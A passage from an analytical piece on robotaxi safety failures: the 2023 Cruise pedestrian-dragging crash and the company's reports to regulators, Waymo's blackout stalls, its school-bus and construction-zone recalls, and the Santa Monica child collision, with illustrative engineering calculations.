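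Theodoridis and colleagues then retrained part of ReCogDrive on edited scenes, with target trajectories that braked at up to 8 m/s². To limit false alarms, they paired every scene that had an object in the car's path with one that had the same object off to the side, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake whenever an image looked edited. Across all distances and objects, the improvement in safe plans rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points. The model also braked for animals, which were not in this training. In unedited images of real stopped vehicles, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8 to 54.2 per cent. The model's score for ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0.

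Each model made one plan per scene, so the test can't show whether a car that replans several times a second would brake a moment later. All six models have publicly released weights, and the results may not apply to the private software of robotaxi companies, whose cars may also have a separate emergency-braking system.

The retrained ReCogDrive also had false alarms. In 0.9 per cent of the original scenes, with nothing added, it planned to cover at least 20 per cent less distance than before, though it never braked harder than 4.5 m/s². Some of those plans may have been sensible. But if a car made one plan a second and 0.9 per cent of its plans slowed it unnecessarily, it would slow unnecessarily about 32 times an hour.

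## The Cruise crash in San Francisco and the pull-over that did harm

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi with nobody on board braked too late in San Francisco, as Uber's car had in Tempe. It stopped, then did further harm by moving off again with a woman trapped underneath and dragging her about 20 feet. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors and, with Waymo, one of two companies then running driverless taxis in the city.

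Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with California's Public Utilities Commission, along with an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre, warns that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the published version is heavily redacted. Philip Koopman, one of the engineers who found the gap in Mobileye's braking formula, combined the two documents into one timeline and drew his own conclusions.

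### The first collision

The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi nearer the kerb. When the light turned green, both drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled.

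| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer |
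| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi had been tracking her for half a minute before the Nissan hit her. While she was crossing the robotaxi's lane, it more than doubled its speed because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The law seems to apply even when the pedestrian is crossing against the signal. When Cruise recalled its software a month after the crash, NHTSA was already looking into two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

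By 4.8 seconds before the impact, the robotaxi's predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. But its planner checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether they would hit each other. Cruise staff later called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", though Koopman considers it quite foreseeable that a car will hit a pedestrian and throw her into the next lane.

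Exponent calculates that the robotaxi would have missed her completely if it had started braking when she landed in its lane. It started half a second later. Exponent also concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and about another second to stop.

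An earlier slowdown would have helped much more than a faster reaction. By a rough calculation from the speeds in the table, if the robotaxi had stayed at 13.5 mph, its speed when she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres away when she landed and could have stopped well short of her, even with the same half-second delay. The slower approach would have added about a second to the trip.

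### The pull-over

After the impact, the robotaxi braked hard, but its left front wheel ran over her before it stopped. Its collision-detection software then classified the crash as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over. It would have ordered an emergency stop if it had classified the crash as a frontal impact with a pedestrian.

The software wrongly registered a side impact because it located the impact from the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. In the final moments, the lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error made the software reject the spot. The car moved off after standing still for about a twentieth of a second.

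The car reached 7.7 mph. The woman's body held it back, a wheel slipped, and the software registered the slip as a fault and stopped the car. Without that fault, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. One of its side cameras had her legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but never classified them as part of a person.

According to Exponent, the root cause was that the software mistook the collision for a side impact. The software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, so its failure to recognise her as a pedestrian didn't affect which manoeuvre it chose. Cruise had therefore programmed its cars to move off by themselves after hitting a possible person from the side. Someone hit from the side can also fall under the wheels, so the rule would have been dangerous even if the software had located every impact correctly.

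### Stopping in the lane or pulling over

The industry calls the end of a fallback manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects to the name because the engineering standard that defines it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk.

A car that stops in its lane holds up traffic and ambulances, and may be hit from behind. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis that blocked roads or got in the way at emergencies. Pulling over clears the lane, but it moves a car that may have misjudged what is around it. Koopman suspects that Cruise chose the immediate pull-over in response to such complaints, though the published investigation doesn't give that reason.

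A calculation with invented numbers shows how a sensible engineer could arrive at Cruise's rule. In this example, the car has touched something at its side, and we count only the further harm and delay caused by its next action. Its third option is to wait for a remote assistant, who looks through the cameras and tells it whether to move.

| Situation after the contact | Probability | Pull over at once | Stay until a crew arrives | Wait for a remote assistant |
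|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody under the car, quiet street | 98.9% | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Nobody under the car, ambulance or fast traffic behind | 1% | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Person under the car | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |
| **Expected cost** | | **1.00** | **1.49** | **0.35** |

Without remote assistance, pulling over is the better rule on average, but it is by far the worst choice when someone is under the car. Testing might not reveal the problem, because there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of 500 contacts would involve a trapped person. Waiting for an assistant is best in this example, even if the assistant overlooks one trapped person in 20. The 50 in the last column comes from that miss rate.

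The average also leaves out what the car has just recorded. Cruise's car had lost track of a pedestrian a few metres away and then run over something. If that raises the probability that a person is under the car to 30 per cent, pulling over has an expected harm of 300, against about 1 for staying put. Pulling over is better only when the probability is below about 0.15 per cent, so the rule should depend on the evidence from each crash.

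Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered the software of 950 cars, estimates that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven only about 5 million miles, so its staff could easily regard the crash as a freak event. A fleet with the same fault could be expected to have between two and 20 such collisions over the 200 million miles Waymo has driven. Cruise updated the software to correct its collision detection, and said the car would have stayed where it was if it had had the update.

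### Koopman's recommendations and what they cost

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) mainly recommends that a car that may have injured somebody should not move until a person has confirmed that it is safe. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging the pedestrian. According to interview notes, one of them saw her land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, so a wait of a few seconds might have been enough to prevent the dragging. Under this rule, however, a car would block a lane after every contact of this kind, and the company would need enough remote staff to respond quickly and keep the blockage short.

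He also wants the software to allow for people it has lost track of, and to check where everyone is, including anyone underneath, before the car moves. That rule would have kept Cruise's car stopped. But cars often lose track of pedestrians who have walked behind a van, and a car that waited to find all of them again would hardly get through a busy junction. Applying the rule only after a collision would avoid most of those delays.

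Koopman would have the car slow down before a crash, when other road users nearby look likely to collide. In a city, predicted paths cross all the time and one person usually gives way, so the car would often slow unnecessarily. Braking sooner for an unidentified object has the same drawback as it had at Uber. NHTSA had opened an investigation into hard braking by Cruise's cars in December 2022, before the crash. Cruise later issued a recall over that problem, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes.

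Koopman's most expensive proposal is to keep a safety driver in each car until the technology is more mature. He thinks a driver would probably have prevented the dragging. That seems right. Even an inattentive driver would notice the car running over somebody, and keeping the car from moving off afterward is easier than spotting a pedestrian in time. But a robotaxi with a paid driver costs at least as much to run as a taxi, and the Tempe crash showed how poorly people watch a machine that rarely fails.

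Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called an ambulance, although the remote assistants knew that the car had hit a pedestrian and calling would have taken almost no effort. A bystander called one about two minutes after the crash.

### A cat under a Waymo

Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco's Mission District killed KitKat, a well-known cat who lived in a corner shop. The car had stopped to pick up passengers. Waymo said the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Video from the shop obtained by Mission Local (2025) shows the cat was under the car for about 25 seconds before the car drove off.

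The video also shows a woman crouching by the front right wheel, trying to get the cat out. In SFist's *Newly Released Video Shows Moment Bodega Cat Was Killed on 16th Street* (2025), she says that the cat retreated further under the car and that she stood up, unsure what to do. The car then pulled away.

Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that Waymo's cars have no memory and lack "object permanence", the understanding that something still exists when it is out of sight. This is too strong as a general claim, because driving software commonly keeps an object's earlier positions, as Uber's did after the Tempe crash. Waymo hasn't released the car's own video, so it isn't publicly known whether the car ever detected the cat.

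In San Francisco in 2023, Cruise's software tracked the victim and then lost track of her. Waymo's car may never have tracked the cat, but it had another clue, a person crouching at its wheel. The car apparently waited until she was clear, which protected her, but it didn't treat her behaviour as evidence that something was underneath. A human driver might not have noticed the cat either, but the woman could have told the driver about it.

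A sensor under the car would detect both cats and people, but every vehicle would need extra hardware. Waymo could instead have its cars ask a remote assistant before moving off whenever someone has been crouching beside a wheel. Passengers would have to wait while the assistant checked, even when the person was only tying a shoelace.

### What Cruise told the regulators

By the morning after the 2023 crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise met several government agencies that day, and its staff decided to let a video of the crash "speak for itself" rather than mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played the full video or tried to, and that a poor internet connection probably disrupted playback in three of the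 meetings. The firm didn't interview the regulators, and a forensic check couldn't establish which video the department had seen. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA, due one day and ten days after the crash, also left out the dragging.

On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The Public Utilities Commission then suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers, as KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports. Two days after the DMV's suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. Its chief executive resigned, and in December it dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The injured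 woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

The official penalties were much smaller. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle the Public Utilities Commission's case and $1.5 million to settle NHTSA's. That November Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and accepted a $500,000 fine, although Quinn Emanuel had not found that anyone at the company set out to mislead regulators. In December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service.

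### Repeated mistakes

Aleksandar Bauranov, a consultant who used to research aviation safety, thinks other companies should have learned from Cruise's mistake and didn't. His article *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in the summer 2026 issue of *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a Waymo that hit a metal barrier eight months after the Cruise crash and then tried to pull over. The barrier had hooked onto the car, which pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles. He adds that robotaxis have kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets, according to NHTSA's crash database.

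Bauranov gives no rate for these incidents. Robotaxis drove far more miles in 2025 than in 2023, so the number of repeats could have risen even if each car had become less likely to make the mistake. But whatever the rate, a company that learns of a fault from a competitor's crash can check its own software for it before anybody else gets hurt.

He wants Congress to give NHTSA a power the Federal Aviation Administration already has over airlines. When one company's car behaved dangerously, the agency would describe the behaviour and set a deadline for every company to test for it and correct it, with each free to choose its own software fix. It would be hard to decide how broadly to describe the behaviour. A narrow order about cars that move with a pedestrian underneath would not have covered Waymo's barrier, while a broad one against moving after any contact would leave cars stopped in traffic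 after every scraped bumper.

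## Waymo cars that stopped too long and cars that did not stop

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Many of the hundreds of Waymo robotaxis on the road there stopped and stayed where they were. In Austin and Atlanta that autumn, other Waymo cars had made the opposite mistake, driving past school buses while children were getting on and off.

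### The power cut in San Francisco

Drivers in California have to treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then goes in order of arrival. Waymo's cars follow the same rule, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. The company had added these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

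The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that the assistants fell behind, and cars stood in traffic waiting for replies. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) repeats figures that Waymo gave the state regulator. Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymos operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. That is nearly two per car and roughly one for every four or five dark signals crossed, though some of the stops may have happened away from dark signals.

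Waymo at first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). When Waymo later disclosed the number, it added that nobody can be certain a car needed the help it got unless an expert reviews each stop by hand. Some cars may therefore have been waiting for permission to do what they would have done correctly anyway.

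At any given time, Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide, half in the United States and half in the Philippines, for some 3,000 cars (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026)). Suppose each assistant takes two minutes to answer a request, so that together they can answer 35 a minute. If 25 requests a minute come in, most cars wait only seconds. If a power cut raises that by 60 per cent, to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits almost nine minutes. The answering time and request rates are invented, but any queue grows in this way when requests come in faster than they can be answered.

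A company can manage with few assistants as long as its cars need help at different times, but in a power cut they all need it within the same hour. Waymo's director of product management told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that the company analyses demand and can add assistants to match, but in December it evidently could not add them fast enough.

### Ambulances, fire engines and buses

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that self-driving cars are generally programmed to stop when they are unsure. The city's filing describes three cases from 20 December in which a stopped Waymo got in the way of emergency crews:

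- Firefighters at the burning substation had to spend time moving a Waymo that was blocking the way for other crews.
- A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance that dispatchers had sent out at 5:14 pm, and it arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo fully blocked Grant Avenue while a fire crew was trying to reach a burning building. The city had sent self-driving car companies two messages to avoid the area, and 21 minutes after the first one, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

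Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, lasting a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One call took 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Stalled Waymos also blocked city buses and trams in at least seven places, delaying one bus or tram by 41 minutes.

The city admits that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Emergency calls rose by about 40 per cent that day, and the large majority were unrelated to robotaxis. But the city recorded 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and it thinks busy staff left many more unrecorded. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because suspending rides did not move the cars that were already stuck.

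Waymo says 96 per cent of the long stops ended when the car drove on. The company told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency crews moved two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The city's records show emergency crews moving cars in at least four incidents.

San Francisco's emergency services were making the same complaint in 2023, before the Cruise crash. According to the transport agency, when a robotaxi is in a crew's way, someone has to walk up to the car and try hand signals, then try to reach the company through the car's speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. In June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo five times without getting an effective response, and the company acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

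### Letting the cars decide for themselves

Waymo's main fix was a software update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also gave its hotline staff more training and began ranking problems by urgency, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives apologised but would not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges.

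The update reduces long stops but probably increases bad crossings. Suppose that crossing without asking is the wrong decision at one dark signal in 1,000. On a day like 20 December, the fleet would make about seven bad crossings and avoid most of the 1,593 long stops. Most bad crossings end with a blown horn and no crash, so the trade-off looks good, but it puts people crossing the junction at risk to help those stuck behind the cars, including the patient waiting for the ambulance. The trade-off is worse where police officers are directing traffic by hand, as they were at some junctions that day, because a car that follows the four-way-stop rule there may drive into traffic an officer has just waved through.

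California has since required the companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and officials can order their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The 30-second rule addresses the problem of the 53-minute phone call. But a company may not be able to clear a street in two minutes when its remote assistants are already overwhelmed, and a car that only a tow truck can move will miss the deadline.

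### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side, is extended. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of such a bus and stopped. Then it drove round the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. In October NHTSA opened an investigation, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

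By 5 December, school officials had counted 20 such incidents in Austin and six in Atlanta (CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*). In one Austin case, the student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a school district letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* reports that Waymo refused, and adds that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Losing a few hours' business a day in one city seems a modest sacrifice until a fix is shown to work.

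On 10 December Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

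Waymo doesn't publish its cost function, but a simple one shows how this can happen. Suppose passing a stop arm carries a penalty of 50, and blocking a priority vehicle carries a penalty of 100 multiplied by the probability that the car is in the way. If the old software estimates that probability at 10 per cent, the penalty is 10 for staying and 50 for leaving, so the car stays. If the new software estimates it at 70 per cent, the penalty for staying rises to 70 and the car leaves. Its behaviour at school buses has changed although nobody changed the rule about school buses, and an engineer who tested only the new predictions might not have checked that behaviour.

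Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The new software puts staying stopped for a school bus ahead of getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, fewer than half of the 26 incidents the two school districts had reported. Citations and reports are different counts, but the gap suggests that the cars were also passing buses for other reasons. The twentieth Austin incident led to a citation after Waymo said it had fixed the software.

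### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of an undivided road to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, uses video to reconstruct what happened next.

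The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, and then the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. No one was hit. The NTSB hasn't yet determined why the assistant gave that answer.

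Five human drivers also broke the law at that bus, but the Waymo had first made the right decision and then reversed it because of a remote assistant's answer. US Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies about remote assistance, and all of them claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on that claim. The assistant in that case was in Michigan, though politicians have worried most about assistants in the Philippines.

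A car can treat an assistant's answer as evidence and not as an order. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that the bus is loading, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the bus is loading is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

That probability is still far too high for the car to move. If hitting a child is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly (a low estimate), the braking formula from the Tempe crash gives a threshold of about 0.1 per cent. A single "No" would bring the probability below that only if assistants were wrong at most about once in 9,000 answers. The car could instead wait until its own cameras show the arms folding in, which rarely takes long.

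If two assistants made their mistakes independently, a "No" from both would reduce the probability to about 0.4 per cent, which is still above the threshold. Asking two assistants would also double the number of requests, and three weeks earlier the company had been unable to answer the ones it had. Assistants who hurry to clear a backlog will presumably make more mistakes.

Human confirmation is better suited to holding a car back than to sending it forward, because an assistant who wrongly tells a car to go may cause a child's death, while wrongly telling it to wait usually only delays the passengers. So a company could let a single assistant hold a car back, but require stronger evidence before anyone overrides a car that has stopped for a hazard. Cars would then stand still for longer and sometimes block ambulances.

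### Buses passed after the recall

The NTSB is also investigating an incident in Austin on 25 March 2026, when a Waymo passed a bus as children were getting on (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymos to check whether a recall had worked. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency found that "a majority of incidents" took place after the date of the fix.

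Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires somebody to record the car and pursue the case. But the new school year was more than two months old when Waymo replied, and the faulty software alone had led to 12 citations in about seven weeks the previous autumn. The cars have probably improved, though the December 2025 recall fixed less than Waymo believed when it declared the work complete.

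### Road closures

Two further recalls in 2026 also concerned cars that kept going.

| Date of report | Cars | What the car might do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drive on while a school bus still has its stop arm out |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road |
| 12 June 2026 | 3,871 | Enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and drive through it at speed |

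NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers the May recall, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the June one. In April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven more cars, in the San Francisco Bay Area, drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up among the warning signs and lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

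Avoiding hazards on a freeway and letting a school bus through are both sensible rules, but each caused trouble when it conflicted with another rule that should have taken precedence. Any two rules can conflict, and the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2 for n rules, grows much faster than the number of rules. The 200 or so rules that nuTonomy's engineers thought they would need for one state's traffic law make about 19,900 pairs, not counting conflicts among three or more rules. Most pairs will never conflict, but engineers can't tell in advance which ones will, and a new release can create a conflict between two rules that had worked together for years.

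Waymo again changed its software's priorities to fix how its cars handle construction zones. The new software ranks these zones higher against other freeway hazards, recognises them better and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June. A car that slows whenever it detects possible roadworks will also sometimes slow for cones left on the hard shoulder when a truck is close behind it at 65 mph.

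On 5 November 2026, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. A planner without a rule for this manoeuvre may treat a patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman who called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the fault.

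Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and it also took its driverless cars off freeways in its other markets. It can keep testing there with a trained person behind the wheel. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman welcomed the restriction and expected it to hurt Waymo's airport trips most. A Waymo going to San Francisco's airport now has to use ordinary streets, which have more junctions and more people walking and cycling, so a rule that protects road workers may put some of those people at greater risk.

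## The Santa Monica collision and the choice of speed

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road from between two stopped vehicles near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Her injuries were minor. Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit her much harder. Its critics reply that a careful driver would have been going more slowly before she appeared.

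### What happened on 24th Street

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), relies on video from the school and the car. The Waymo had dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left onto 24th Street and continued north with nobody on board. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, went towards its front and quickly crossed the road between it and the next vehicle, a Chevrolet Suburban. The tall SUV was between her and the approaching Waymo.

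The Waymo was going 17 mph. It braked, but hit the pedestrian near its right front headlight. She was crossing from the car's left, so she had almost cleared it. The car stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the far kerb. A remote human assistant in Michigan called 911. The car stayed where it was until the assistant directed it to the kerb, unlike Cruise's car, which had moved off by itself with a woman underneath.

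Police said the girl had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, infers that the car was probably breaking the lower limit moments before. This is possible, but the published facts don't establish it. If the girl came into view 5 metres before the impact, the car was then about 7 metres past the end of the zone. It could have left the zone at exactly 15 mph and reached 17 mph by then with an acceleration of just under 1 m/s², which is gentle for a car that has recently turned a corner. Newton also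 says the NTSB found no evidence of speeding, but the agency's preliminary account contains no such finding.

### Six miles an hour or fourteen

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, published five days after the collision, says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It adds that, according to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB hasn't published an impact speed, so both impact speeds come from Waymo.

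The attentive human is a reference driver, a model of how a person would have reacted. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes NIEON, the reference driver that Waymo uses to test its software. The name stands for a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. One part predicts when such a driver would respond, and another predicts how they would brake or swerve. Waymo's researchers based both on data about human drivers.

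The tests cover situations where another road user does something surprising and the car must respond urgently. Waymo's engineers collect these situations from human crashes and near misses, their own road testing, and experts' knowledge of the conditions in which the cars will operate. They stage many of them on a test track and record what the sensors detect. They can then run each new version of the software in simulation on those recordings, which include real sensor noise. For scenes that are hard to stage, they simulate the sensor data too. They use further track tests to check whether the simulations were accurate.

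The engineers run NIEON in the same situations and compare the collisions and the risk of serious injury. They group the situations by the type of conflict and the kind of road user involved, and the software has to roughly match or beat NIEON in each group. Without the groups, good results with cars could hide bad results with pedestrians. The software may still do worse in a single situation. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to beat NIEON every time, partly because the model has an unfair advantage. It tries braking, swerving left and swerving right and counts only the best result, while a real driver has to pick one.

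NIEON sets a high standard in other ways too. It never looks away from the road, as all real drivers sometimes do, so nobody drives this well for a whole trip. When Waymo's researchers reconstructed real fatal collisions and replaced the responding driver with NIEON, the risk of serious injury fell by 84 per cent. A collision at under 6 mph, compared with 14 mph for NIEON, is a good result by that standard.

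But Waymo also built the model and ran the comparison, and all six of the 2022 paper's authors worked for the company. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which presents a newer model, had four Waymo employees among its authors, and Waymo paid for part of Delft University of Technology's work on it. This doesn't make the models wrong, and peer review offers some protection. Still, nobody outside the company can check the 14 mph figure for Santa Monica until Waymo publishes the simulation's inputs, such as how far away the girl was when she became visible.

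The model also doesn't cover what an attentive driver would have done a few seconds earlier. In the comparison, the human is in "this same situation", which appears to mean passing the same queue at the same 17 mph.

### Koopman's reply

Koopman (2026) disputes Waymo's claim in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He takes it to rest on a model like NIEON, which judges a driver only from the moment the hazard is visible. He says a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risk before then, since there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. He thinks a child appearing from between cars at school drop-off is an ordinary event that any driver should expect.

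He makes the same complaint about Zoox, another robotaxi company. Six days earlier, one of its cars had hit the door of a parked vehicle as the driver opened it, and Zoox called the contact unavoidable. Koopman answers that somebody who has just parked will probably get out soon, so a careful driver might slow down or leave more room.

He adds in Axios' *Robot vs. human* that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. He also suggests that a careful driver might have taken a different route. Austin's school district had already asked Waymo to stay off the road at drop-off and pick-up times, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's district made a similar request. In Santa Monica, though, the Waymo was there because a passenger had wanted a ride to that stop. Without the Waymo, the passenger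 might well have come in a car with a human driver, who would have left by the same crowded street.

In Waymo's favor, its car was going 8 mph below the posted limit, so Koopman's picture of a robot driving obliviously at the limit doesn't fit this case very well, although the car may still have been accelerating after its turn. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco points out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones and many people don't. He adds that the collision would have been far worse at a higher speed, which is true, but Koopman makes the same argument.

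Koopman's standard also has a weakness, because he doesn't say how slowly the careful driver would have gone. After a collision, one can always name a speed that would have prevented it. NIEON at least gives engineers a number to test against before anybody gets hurt. Engineers could give Koopman's driver a number too, by measuring how fast careful people drive past a queue of cars at a school in the morning, and then run the reference driver from that speed.

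### Five metres of warning

The effect of the approach speed can be calculated. Suppose the girl becomes visible when the car is D metres from her path. The car travels for a delay of ρ seconds before its brakes take effect, then brakes at b. If it can't stop in time, its speed at impact is

v_impact = √(v² − 2b(D − ρv))

The table assumes a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Neither value was measured in Santa Monica.

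| Approach speed | Distance needed to stop | Impact speed with 5 m of warning | Impact speed with 3 m of warning | Time to drive 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 11.2 m | 22 mph | 25 mph | 8.9 s |
| 20 mph | 7.7 m | 15 mph | 19 mph | 11.2 s |
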